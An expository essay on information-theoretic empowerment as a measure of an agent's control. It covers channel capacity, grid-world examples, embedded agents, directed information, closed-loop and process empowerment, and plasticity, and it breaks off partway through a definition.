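# Empowerment as a measure of control when the agent is part of its environment

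## What empowerment measures and what an embedded agent is

Empowerment measures how much an agent, such as an animal, a person or a robot, could influence its own future. It is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that the agent's possible actions could carry into its later sensor readings. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a single measure for goods that seem to have little in common. Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all increase what the agent could do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies empowerment to a person who shares an environment with a robot.

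To calculate empowerment, we treat the agent as the sender on a communication channel. The agent picks a signal, the world carries it, and a sensor registers what arrives. But an animal or a robot is part of the world it acts on. It is made of the same kind of matter as its surroundings and follows the same laws, and whatever happens inside it just before it acts is another event in that world. To work out how much control such an agent has, we have to start from what the bits of empowerment count.

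### Entropy, information and capacity

The mathematics of empowerment comes from the engineering of telegraphs and telephones. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set aside what a message means and treated it as one selection from a set of possible messages. An engineer has to design a line that works for every message in the set, because nobody knows in advance which one the sender will choose. Empowerment likewise depends on what could be sent.

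The basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. A variable whose two outcomes have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 has an entropy of 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits, written H(0.1).

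Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The value of the formula is the same if X and Y are exchanged.

A channel is a table of conditional probabilities p(y|x), which lists how likely each output is after each input. The table leaves open how often the sender uses each input, and the mutual information depends on that. Channel capacity removes the dependence by taking the best case:

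C = max I(X;Y), over all choices of p(x).

A switch has two positions, and a lamp is supposed to light when the switch is up. If the lamp always follows the switch, knowing the switch's position removes all uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information between them equals the lamp's entropy. That entropy is largest when both positions are used equally often, so the capacity is 1 bit. A person who sets the switch to up nine times out of ten sends only 0.47 bits per use, but the capacity is still 1 bit.

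If faulty wiring makes the lamp do the opposite of what it should 10% of the time, either switch position leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, so the capacity is 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits. The table below gives this case and some others, with the switch up half the time.

| How the lamp behaves | Uncertainty about the lamp | Uncertainty left once the switch is known | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
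| Always follows the switch | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always does the opposite | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Does the opposite 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Disconnected, flickers at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Disconnected, stays dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lamp wired backwards scores as well as one wired correctly, since anyone who knows the wiring can still turn it on or off. Empowerment measures dependable influence, whether or not the result matches the label on the switch.

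A 10% fault removes almost half the capacity, which may seem surprising. Shannon described the same effect on a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line transmits 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the errors, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If the line is so noisy that its output is unrelated to its input, half the symbols still come out right by chance, but it transmits no information.

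The figure of 0.53 bits per flick is an average over many flicks, since one flick of a switch can't send 0.53 of a yes-or-no answer. Shannon proved that, with a suitable code, 1,000 flicks of the faulty switch can carry close to 531 bits of message with as few errors as one likes, and that no code can do better. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* interprets empowerment the same way, as a statement about repeated uses in the limit. The number therefore applies less literally to an agent that will act only once.

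Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, that without noise the capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach. A dial with ten positions gives log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, if each position produces a different brightness. If the lamp has only four brightness levels, the same dial gives 2 bits.

With noise, finding the best input probabilities usually takes a computer. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It takes the table p(y|x) and returns the capacity, together with input probabilities that achieve it. Suppose that "up" always lights the lamp but "down" turns it off only half the time. The algorithm runs as follows:

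1. Start with even odds, 0.5 for each position. The lamp is then on 75% of the time.
2. Score each position by how far the lamp's behaviour after it departs from the lamp's average behaviour. The formula is Σ p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x)/p(y)], and it gives 0.415 bits for "up" and 0.208 for "down". Their average, 0.311, is the mutual information at even odds.
3. Multiply each probability by 2 raised to the power of its score and rescale so that the two add up to 1. "Up" rises to 0.536 and "down" falls to 0.464.
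4. Repeat until the numbers stop moving. They settle at 0.6 and 0.4, where both positions score 0.322 bits, and that is the capacity.

Salge and colleagues warn that an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because the algorithm updates each probability by multiplying it. Someone has to list the possible actions before the algorithm runs.

### The perception-action loop

To apply this to an agent, researchers need to specify the input and the output. Klyubin and colleagues use a perception-action loop with three variables at each time step: the sensor S, the actuator A, and the rest of the system R. R determines the sensor reading, and the agent chooses its action based on that reading. The action and R together produce the next R, which determines the next reading. Salge and colleagues also draw a version with a fourth variable, the agent's memory, through which older readings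 can affect the action.

For a person in a room with a lamp, S might be the image on the retina and A the command to the hand. R, the "rest", is then everything else, including the switch, the wiring, the lamp, and most of the person's own body, such as the arm. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from A, through R, to a later S.

The channel ends at the agent's own sensor so that empowerment counts only control whose results the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result of the firing, directly or indirectly, the patient will never know of this control, and the measure leaves it out. The measure also depends on which sensor readings are counted, so two researchers could agree about every physical fact and still report different numbers. For example,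 turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are the same action if only the visible page counts, but different actions if the feel of the moving hand counts too.

### Observing and intervening

The loop's arrow from sensor to action makes control harder to measure. Because of it, the state of the room at one moment is a common cause of what the agent does and of what its sensor registers next. For example, a person may reach for the switch at dusk, just as a light detector turns on the lamp. The records would show a correlation between reaching for the switch and the lamp turning on, even if the switch were disconnected.

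*Directed Information* (2026), a monograph on information flow between sequences, gives the simplest version of this case. X and Y both copy a variable Z, and no causal arrow runs from X to Y. If Z is a fair coin flip, an observer sees that X and Y always match, and their mutual information is 1 bit. Measuring the influence of X on Y requires intervening on X. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X = x) means replacing whatever normally determines X with the fixed value x and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. Y still copies Z under this intervention, so its probabilities are the same for every x, and the influence of X on Y is 0.

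Taking the maximum over input probabilities does not fix this. In the watched version of the example, the table p(y|x) is the same as for a perfect switch, so the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm would return a capacity of 1 bit for a variable with no influence. Klyubin and colleagues observe that mutual information is symmetric and so has no causal direction, whereas capacity "requires complete control over X". That control has to be established when someone fills in the table. Salge and colleagues accordingly define the channel by interventions, so that the entry for each action describes what follows when something outside the loop sets that action. They note that observed data can also be used, but only if one can rule out common causes and reverse influence.

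Observing behavior can also understate empowerment. If a person always leaves the switch up, nothing in the records varies, so the observed mutual information is 0, even though the working switch still gives the person 1 bit of empowerment.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) connects empowerment with how children and adults learn about causes, and compares ideal interventions with real actions. The variables under study do not cause an ideal intervention, which acts directly on its target and affects later variables only through that target. Deliberate actions are often close enough to this ideal to justify a causal conclusion. But real experimenters choose which experiment to run based on their picture of the world, so their interventions have causes that the usual formalism leaves out.

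An intervention does not have to be feasible. As Yiu and colleagues point out, the claim that the moon causes the tides means that the tides would change if somebody could move the moon, even though nobody can. So a theorist can define an agent's action channel by imagining the agent's actions set to different values, without needing anything outside the universe to set them. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it assumes that the theorist already knows which variable to set and what to hold fixed.

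### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain what changes when an agent is inside its world. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can imagine the results of different inputs and choose the best one. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

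Emmy, an embedded agent, is part of the environment she is trying to affect, so she has no separate function to feed inputs into. Her action is a fact about that environment like any other, and she takes only one. The environment is also bigger than she is, so she cannot hold a full model of it in her head.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic because they stand outside their environment and interact with it only through defined inputs and outputs. The standard theoretical example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, so AIXI cannot appear in any of the worlds it considers. Agents like Emmy are embedded. They have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and change themselves, and are made of the same kinds of parts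 as the things around them.

Alexei's empowerment is straightforward. If his controller has eight buttons, each either pressed or released, he has 256 possible inputs at any moment and at most 8 bits of influence. The game's code determines how many of those bits affect the screen. A real Alexei is also embedded, in the room with the console, but the dualistic description works for him because the game cannot act directly on his brain.

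One reader of the online version of *Embedded Agency* was surprised that Emmy does not use a causal model and that Pearl's work goes uncited. The complaint is fair, since interventions define what it means for a lamp to depend on a switch. But intervening on Emmy's action requires a variable that represents it, and no variable in her world is already marked as her action.

An action channel needs a variable that counts as the action, alternative values the variable could have taken, and a boundary that determines whose action it is. The controller gives Alexei all three, but each is open to doubt in Emmy's case.

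The capacity of Emmy's channel depends on which variable counts as her action. If it is the position of a working switch, the capacity is 1 bit. If it is the decision in her brain, and her finger does the opposite 10% of the time, the capacity is 0.53 bits. Physics does not determine whether the action is located in her brain, her finger or the nerve between them.

It is harder to establish what would follow from the actions an agent doesn't take. Suppose Emmy pushes the switch up. The table for the channel also needs a row for "down", but nothing that happens at that moment shows what belongs in it. She has pushed the switch down on other evenings, but those evenings also differed in whatever made her do so. If she tries to fill in the row herself, she has to reason about an action she may already know she won't take.

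Empowerment depends on where the boundary around the agent is drawn. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same code and the same experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as though it were controlling both. For example, two such robots could each control a switch for a lamp that lights only when the switches are in different positions. If the boundary contains one robot and the other switch is held still, the capacity is 1 bit. If it contains both robots, as one agent making one decision, the switches always match, so the lamp stays dark whatever the agent decides and the capacity is 0.

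## The 2005 definition and the free actions it assumes

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) tested empowerment in grid worlds small enough to check by hand. Its definition assumes that nothing in the world influences what the agent does, which causes problems when the agent is embedded in that world.

### A sequence of actions and one reading

Their model is the perception-action loop of sensor S, actuator A and rest R, for an agent without memory. An action may affect the sensor at once, much later or a little at a time, so a definition has to settle when to look. Klyubin and colleagues chose a simple rule. The agent acts for n steps, and only the sensor reading after the last step counts:

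Eₙ = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ₊₁), over all choices of p(a₁, …, aₙ).

This is n-step empowerment. The sequence is open-loop, meaning the agent chooses all of it before starting and does not react to anything along the way. Each sequence can then be treated as one large action, and the method for a single flick of a switch applies unchanged. In *Empowerment*, their other paper of that year, Klyubin and colleagues note that the measure could use the whole series of readings instead of the last one or, for an agent with memory, what it remembers.

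Their first world is an endless square grid. The agent can move left, right, forward or back, or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its exact position. Nothing is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. One step gives five cells, its own and four neighbours. Each further step adds a ring, and after n steps the total is 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n), so

Eₙ = log₂(2n² + 2n + 1).

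The agent's empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five. At five steps it can choose from 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, but they lead to only 61 different cells. Klyubin and colleagues treat all the sequences that lead to the same cell as one "logical" action.

The result depends on which actions are listed, including whether the agent can stand still. If it can't, five steps always leave it an odd number of cells from its start. It can then reach only 36 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.17 bits, about three quarters of a bit less than when standing still is allowed.

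### The box

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box in one cell. If the box is fixed, it blocks the agent's way, and five-step empowerment near it falls as low as 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells. An agent right next to the box can no longer reach the box's cell, nor the two farthest cells straight behind it, since walking around the box takes two extra steps.

If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits. The agent still reaches the same 61 cells, but it can now arrive in a cell with the box in different places. With two steps and the box immediately to its right, the agent can reach 13 cells. In three of them, it can arrive with the box either untouched or pushed one cell over. For example, it can end where it started by staying put, or by pushing the box right and stepping back. That makes 16 distinguishable results, or exactly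 4 bits, compared with 3.70 bits with no box.

| Box | Does the agent sense it? | Five-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Fixed | Yes or no | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable | No | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Pushable | Yes | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

An agent that can push the box but not sense it gains no empowerment from the box. Salge and colleagues point out that a sensor for the box lets the agent distinguish states it was already bringing about, but does not let it bring about any new ones. Empowerment can therefore rise because the agent senses more or because it can do more, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

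The number of steps matters as much as the sensor. In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that one-step empowerment ranges from 1 to 2.32 bits and depends only on the walls right around the agent. Ten-step empowerment ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and tends to be higher in cells with a shorter average path to the rest of the maze. Salge and colleagues observe that with 100 steps the agent could get from any cell to any other. Every cell would then score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so empowerment would not distinguish between them. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do and see everything has no reason to prefer one place to another.

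### What a dead agent can do

A maze with a predator needs one more rule, which Klyubin and colleagues give in a footnote. Once the agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so every row of the channel's table is identical and empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues build on this rule by equating zero empowerment with death, and say that an agent that seeks empowerment will therefore avoid dying.

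Assigning zero empowerment to a dead agent is a modelling convention. A mouse that a cat has eaten has no actuator left, so one could equally say that its empowerment is undefined. Klyubin and colleagues keep the actuator variable A in the model after the mouse is gone, but its value no longer affects anything. This is convenient because the same formula covers every state of the world, but it means that the model keeps the agent's boundary, as the theorist first drew it, after the agent has ceased to exist.

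Zero empowerment also does not imply death. A prisoner in a bare cell who can't change anything the sensor registers has zero empowerment but is alive. The footnote covers only agents that are already dead. An agent that is about to die but can choose between two deaths with different final sensor readings has 1 bit of empowerment, unless the modeller also assigns the same reading to all deaths.

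### Removing the arrow

Both 2005 papers show the perception-action loop in two diagrams. In one, an arrow runs from each sensor reading to the next action. In the other, which accompanies the definition of empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues removed that arrow, so no arrow runs from the world to the actions. Their caption reads, "Actions are independent of system's state (agent with “free will”)."

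Like Pearl's interventions, the removal prevents a common cause, such as dusk, from being mistaken for control over the lamp. The maximum also requires the removal, because it is taken over every possible p(a), and an agent can't choose p(a) if its sensor readings already determine what it does. This is why Klyubin and colleagues write that capacity requires complete control over the input.

The 2005 paper puts "free will" in quotation marks, and its results don't depend on whether anyone has it. They do require someone or something to have complete control. Alexei has complete control over his video game, but Emmy has no such control because her sensors, her brain and the room all act on her hand.

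Three years later, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) gave a fuller defence in *Keep Your Options Open*. They want to know what an agent could do, so they disregard what it does. They compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the body that remains, the "empty shell". In the controller's place they connect an unlimited source of randomness, independent of everything else in the system, which picks the actions. Any correlation between this source and a later sensor reading must therefore have come through the actions.

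An engineer can do this with a robot by disconnecting the control program, sending random commands to the motors and recording what the sensors register. This is practical because the robot has a clear boundary between controller and body. An animal doesn't, because its brain is living tissue with weight, warmth and a blood supply, and what its muscles can do depends on the state of its nerves. In the 2005 model the controller is only an arrow, so removing it leaves everything else unchanged. In an embedded agent the controller is also part of R, so anyone who removes it has to decide how much of R to remove with it.

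The source of randomness has a similar problem. Inside a world that contains everything, any real source is one more object with a past, and that past may also have affected the lamp. Klyubin and colleagues can reply that the source, like a hand that moves the moon, only has to be imaginable. But the theorist still has to decide where to connect it. (What happens to the measure if the arrow goes back in is a later subject.)

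Removing the arrow also takes away the agent's knowledge of its situation, even though that knowledge is harmless. Suppose an electrician tosses a coin each morning to decide whether "up" or "down" will turn a lamp on. If the agent doesn't know the day's wiring, the lamp is on half the time whatever the agent does, and the agent's empowerment is 0. If the agent knows the wiring, it has full control of the lamp and its empowerment is 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues therefore added a version in 2008 that calculates empowerment separately in each context, such as each day's wiring, and averages the results. A context can be the true state of the world or only what the agent can work out from its own past readings. Salge and colleagues give the general ordering: empowerment without context is at most empowerment with partial context, which is at most empowerment with the full state. The best probabilities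 for each action may now differ between contexts, so the world does affect how the agent should act, but within a context each action is still drawn freely.

### Why the best case

Without its controller, the agent has possible actions but no probabilities for them, so whoever calculates its empowerment has to choose the probabilities. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) considers the two natural choices: giving every action the same probability, or using the probabilities that maximize the information.

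Their example is an agent with 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks each action with equal probability, it ends up in the first state 99% of the time. The outcome then has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, and since only the choice is random, that is also the mutual information between action and outcome. By this measure the agent has almost no influence. The capacity, however, is 1 bit, which the agent reaches by giving the last action a probability of one half and dividing the other half among the remaining 99 in any way. The agent can choose between two results, as with a working light switch, which also has a capacity of 1 bit.

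Equal probabilities also make the result depend on how the actions are listed. If an engineer merges the 99 equivalent actions into one entry, the figure for even choice rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, although the robot has not changed. Capacity is 1 bit under either list. This is an advantage for an embedded agent, because its actions do not come in a numbered list, and two observers may well count a wave of the hand differently. Using capacity only removes the effect of duplicates, so observers who disagree about whether the agent has the odd action at all will still disagree about the capacity.

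Jung and colleagues also analysed an example world with three states and two actions. In one state the two actions lead to different places, which gives 1 bit. Another state is a trap that the agent can never leave. As the number of steps grows, a growing share of the possible action sequences end in the trap. At five steps there are 32 sequences, and choosing each with equal probability yields about 0.19 bits. The capacity stays at 1 bit because it uses the probabilities that maximise the information, so extra sequences that end in the same place don't reduce it.

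So capacity is the better measure of what an agent's body and surroundings allow, but it doesn't reflect how well the agent chooses its actions. In the same example, an agent that finds the useful action among its 100 only once in a hundred tries gets the same score as an agent that knows exactly which one it is. Belikov (2026) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that empowerment is a property of the state, the dynamics and the available actions, not of the agent's policy.

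### What the agent could do and what it does

The probabilities behind the score are used to calculate an agent's potential influence, not to predict its behaviour. Critics can object that no animal divides its choices in the proportions that a capacity algorithm returns, but nobody who works on empowerment disputes this. Klyubin and colleagues wrote in 2005 that an agent's potential to change the world generally differs from the change it actually makes. Salge and colleagues add that even an agent that seeks empowerment does not act on the capacity-achieving probabilities and only calculates how it could affect the world. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes the maximising policy as "a device for scoring the state", not a prediction of what a person will do.

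An agent's realised influence is the information that passes under the policy it actually follows. It can never exceed empowerment, because that policy is one of those over which the maximum is taken. Belikov calls it on-policy empowerment. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call it effective empowerment in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, and credit the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy. They illustrate it with a hiker. At a peak with trails leading down on every side, the hiker has a great deal of potential influence over where they will be in an hour. An agent that maximises potential influence climbs to the peak and stays there, while one that maximises realised influence walks down by a different trail each time.

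*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of behaviour in one learning system. One policy carries out various skills from wherever the agent is, which gives a lower bound on the empowerment of that place. Another steers the agent to places where this estimate is high. In Crafter, a survival game with tools and enemies, the agents learned early in training to build houses at night when enemies appeared. The estimate covered only influence over the agent's inventory. If it had included health, full control would have meant being able to lower the agent's health as well as raise it.

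The gap between the two policies is not a problem if empowerment is used to rate places. A house is a good place to be even if the agent never tries everything it could do from there. The objection is stronger if empowerment is meant to measure control, because that use requires an explanation of why an option the agent is certain never to take should add to its control.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, responded by dividing empowerment into several quantities. Polani, one of the measure's three inventors, is a co-author. They use the term "free choice assumption" for the idea that the agent can adopt any probabilities, and they distinguish two ways a score can mislead.

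Empowerment is objective if the table contains the true effects of each action, and subjective if it contains what the agent believes about those effects. A person who flicks a disconnected switch at dusk, just as the lamp comes on for another reason, may believe they have 1 bit of control when they have none.

The other concerns the choice of action. An agent with goals will not use every distribution over its actions, and the fewer it is willing to use, the less influence it exerts. Wilson and colleagues call the influence it does exert actual empowerment, as opposed to potential empowerment. In an example they take from Polani, a football player can send the ball to many places, but one who wants to score and has an open goal in front of them will send it to only one. Ideally, one would know the agent's true empowerment, meaning what it can in fact do given both its mistaken beliefs and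 its preferences. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no working definition of it.

They tested the quantities they could calculate on a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. A coin toss decides which arm has cheese at its end and which has an electric shock. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows which side has the cheese. Once it enters an arm, it stays there and keeps getting the same observation. The agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct, so its objective and subjective empowerment are equal.

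- At the start, left and right both mean an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one action. With the cue, that makes two distinguishable options and 1 bit.
- In either arm, nothing the agent does changes what it observes, and it has 0 bits. This holds even if it has found the cheese.
- After the cue, the agent knows which arm holds the cheese. All three actions now lead to different observations, and it has log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

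Information about the maze gave the agent more control without changing its body or the maze. The figures depend on what counts as an observation. Wilson and colleagues report that empowerment is already at its maximum before the first move in a standard software version of the same maze, where the agent also observes its own position.

An agent that likes cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. Because its behaviour never varies, Wilson and colleagues put its actual empowerment at 0 throughout, even though it reliably gets what it wants. An agent that wandered at random would have more actual empowerment but would get less cheese. So realised influence can't simply replace potential influence as the measure of control, since it drops to 0 in the most decisive agents.

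Potential empowerment and realised influence are both the maximum of I(A; S) over some set of distributions that the agent could adopt. The set contains every distribution for potential empowerment, and only the agent's own policy for realised influence. True empowerment would need a set between these extremes, and Wilson and colleagues do not propose a way to find it. Physics is of little help in choosing one. If the laws are deterministic and the set contains only what an agent in exactly this physical state will do, its only member gives a single action probability 1. Every embedded agent would then score 0, including the footballer and the dead mouse.

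### One distribution for probing and acting

*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) treats the gap as an engineering problem. Earlier robot controllers used two separate sets of actions. To estimate empowerment, they simulated small random commands around a path on which the robot does nothing, but never sent those commands to the motors. To move the robot, they calculated in which direction empowerment increases and pushed the robot that way.

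The method treats the robot's future state as a signal with noise on it. For a single command and a single state variable, the capacity is

C = ½ log₂(1 + F²P/N),

where P is how much the commands may vary, N is the variance of the noise, and F is how strongly the final state responds to a change in the command. If P is three times N and F is 1, the capacity is ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit. If F² is 5, it is ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. Adding a constant to every command shifts the outcome but leaves the formula as it is, so in a simple linear system the average command has no effect on capacity. In most real machines it does, because F depends on where the robot is heading. A pole that hangs down barely responds to a small push, while a pole balanced on its end responds a great deal.

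Chung and colleagues therefore let the average command differ from zero. Their controller holds one distribution over command sequences, with a mean and a spread. The spread determines how many bits the robot could send around the planned path, and the controller adjusts the mean to maximize that number. The robot then carries out the first command of the mean sequence, and the controller plans again from the new state, as is usual in model predictive control, a common method in robotics.

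With this controller, a simulated one-legged hopper dropped on the ground got up and held a crouch without being instructed to stand. The older type of controller failed to stabilise it. Chung and colleagues also tried to swing up and balance pendulums using a reward given only when the pendulum is already upright. All four planning methods failed with this reward alone. For a pole on a cart, one of the methods kept the pole upright 81% of the time with empowerment alone and 100% with empowerment and the reward combined. On a double pendulum, the same method went from 0% to 86% with the combination, but two of the others stayed at 0%. The results also depend on how far ahead the controller plans, and planning further ahead does not always help.

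The new controller from Chung and colleagues narrows the gap between the empowerment score and the robot's behaviour. It measures empowerment around a plan that the robot has begun to carry out, whereas earlier controllers measured it around doing nothing. But the robot executes only the mean of the plan, and the score comes from the spread of variations around that mean. Those variations exist only in the simulation, where the controller sets them freely and no sensor reading or physical cause determines which one occurs.

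## Adding feedback: directed information and plasticity, 2011 to 2025

The 2005 definition of empowerment removes the arrow from an agent's sensor to its actions. Real agents act on what they sense, and much of their control depends on this feedback. A driver with closed eyes has the same pedals and steering wheel but can't keep the car on the road. If we restore the arrow without changing the formula, however, it no longer measures only the agent's control, because mutual information also includes the world's influence on the agent.

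### Counting one direction only

Suppose a lamp is set on or off at random every minute, and the switch next to it does nothing. Each minute, a person sets the switch to match the lamp's state a minute earlier. After ten minutes, nine of the ten switch positions are copies of lamp states, so the two records share 9 bits of mutual information, even though the person has no influence on the lamp. *Directed Information* gives the general case, in which two sequences of length n share n − 1 bits but only one influences the other.

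Setting the switch from outside, as Klyubin and colleagues did, gives the right answer here. But it also stops the agent from reacting, which defeats the purpose of putting the arrow back. A better measure would let the agent react without counting its reactions.

Communication engineers already had a measure that accounts for feedback. Hans Marko developed a theory of two-way communication in the 1960s with human conversation in mind, and applied it to a pair of monkeys. James Massey gave the theory's central quantity its present form in 1990 and named it directed information.

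In each step i, the agent takes an action Aᵢ and then receives an observation Oᵢ, which is another word for a sensor reading. Aⁱ stands for all the actions up to step i, and Oⁱ for all the observations. I(X;Y|Z) is the information that X gives about Y to someone who already knows Z. The directed information from actions to observations is

I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) = Σ I(Aⁱ; Oᵢ | Oⁱ⁻¹), summed over i from 1 to n.

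Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the next observation, given all earlier observations. It excludes later actions, so an action that copies an observation can't count as its cause.

Two steps are enough to show where the rest of the mutual information goes. If we take the four variables in order of time, it splits into three parts:

I(A₁,A₂; O₁,O₂) = I(A₁;O₁) + I(O₁;A₂|A₁) + I(A₁,A₂;O₂|O₁).

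The middle part is the agent's reaction, meaning what the first observation reveals about the second action. The other two parts add up to the directed information from actions to observations. The same split works for any number of steps:

I(Aⁿ;Oⁿ) = I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) + Σ I(Oⁱ⁻¹; Aᵢ | Aⁱ⁻¹).

This is the conservation law of directed information. Marko had discussed the idea earlier, and Massey and his son Peter proved the law in 2005. For the bored person, the law gives 9 = 0 + 9. If an agent ignores its observations, the reaction term is 0 and directed information equals mutual information, so open-loop agents keep their earlier scores.

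### Empowerment with feedback

Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2011), used directed information to define empowerment for agents that react. Such an agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each next action after everything that has happened so far. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum directed information, I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ), over policies. Capdepuy notes that Klyubin, unaware of Massey's work, had arrived at an equivalent quantity by adding an external variable as the source of the information.

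Capdepuy separates feedback from context. Context is what the agent knows before it starts, while feedback arrives as it acts. In the earlier example, an electrician tosses a coin each morning to decide which way a switch works, and knowing the day's wiring is context. Suppose the agent doesn't know the wiring but can flick the switch twice. If it must choose both flicks in advance, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever it chooses, so the agent has 0 bits of control over the final state. If it can look at the lamp after the first flick, it learns the wiring and can use the second flick to choose the final state, which gives it 1 bit of control.

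Feedback doesn't always help. A switch that fails 10% of the time, independently on each flick, carries 0.53 bits per flick whether or not the agent watches the lamp, because past failures don't help predict the next one. Looking at the lamp to learn the wiring does help, because the wiring stays the same all day.

The electrician example measures control over the lamp's final state only. Capdepuy distinguishes channels that end at the last state from channels that include every state along the way. The capacities of the two are endpoint capacity and trajectory capacity. For two actions and the last state, his formula is

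I(A₁;O₂) + I(A₂;O₂|O₁,A₁),

which gives 1 bit for the electrician's lamp. He defined these quantities but used no feedback over several steps in his own simulations.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, did run such simulations. In the main one, a robot on a grid has to cross a bridge three cells long, with water on both sides and an open area at the far end. Wind has a set probability of moving the robot to a random neighbouring cell instead of letting it take the step it chose. If the robot falls into the water, its empowerment drops to zero permanently.

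Open-loop empowerment falls as the robot approaches the middle of the bridge, because many action sequences chosen in advance end in the water. A robot that always moves towards higher empowerment therefore stays on the near side. With feedback, the robot can correct its course after each gust, and its empowerment rises steadily as it crosses.

They also tested the score as a safety aid. A simple controller always steered an agent to the right along a hallway, where a horseshoe-shaped obstacle could trap it. Mixing in actions that raise empowerment got the agent around the obstacle. When the agent moved at random 20% of the time, the open-loop score no longer helped, but the score with feedback still did.

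Process empowerment, as Tiomkin and colleagues call their measure, is the maximum over policies of the information that the actions and the intermediate observations together carry about the last observation. For two steps this is

I(A₁,O₁,A₂; O₂) = I(A₁;O₂) + I(O₁;O₂|A₁) + I(A₂;O₂|O₁,A₁).

The formula for process empowerment has one term that Capdepuy's lacks, I(O₁;O₂|A₁), which has nothing to do with control. If the robot had no motors and the wind pushed it around, its position would still depend partly on where it was a step earlier, so its process empowerment would be above 0 even though it controlled nothing.

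Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the effect of noise. They describe a purer version without the intermediate observations, but they kept the impure one because they could extend the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to calculate it. When there is no wind, the extra term is 0 and process and open-loop empowerment are equal, as their results confirm. The gap between the two scores grows with the wind, and some of that gap is drift that the robot did not cause. The hallway results are therefore good evidence that the score can guide an agent through noise, but weaker evidence of how many bits of control the agent has.

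### Plasticity

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) reversed the direction of empowerment to measure how much an agent's observations influence its actions, which they called plasticity. They model the agent as a function from the history of actions and observations to probabilities for the next action, and the environment as a function from the same history to probabilities for the next observation. The two share an interface, which is a finite set of possible actions and a finite set of possible observations.

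In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Abel (2025) gives the example of a caterpillar that comes across a fire, a bird or a flower. If the caterpillar would have done the same thing without seeing any of them, it has no plasticity.

The term "plasticity" comes from biology and neuroscience, where it usually means that experience changes the organism itself. Abel and colleagues define it more broadly. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees has positive plasticity if the temperature varies unpredictably, even though it never learns. But an animal that forms a memory and doesn't yet act on it has none. They point out that one can replace the actions in the formula with the agent's memory or current policy, which would capture that kind of learning.

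Ordinary directed information compares two sequences that both begin at the first step and have the same length. That is inconvenient for plasticity, which may decline over an agent's life. Abel and colleagues therefore defined a generalised directed information between any two windows of time. For actions a to b and observations c to d, it is

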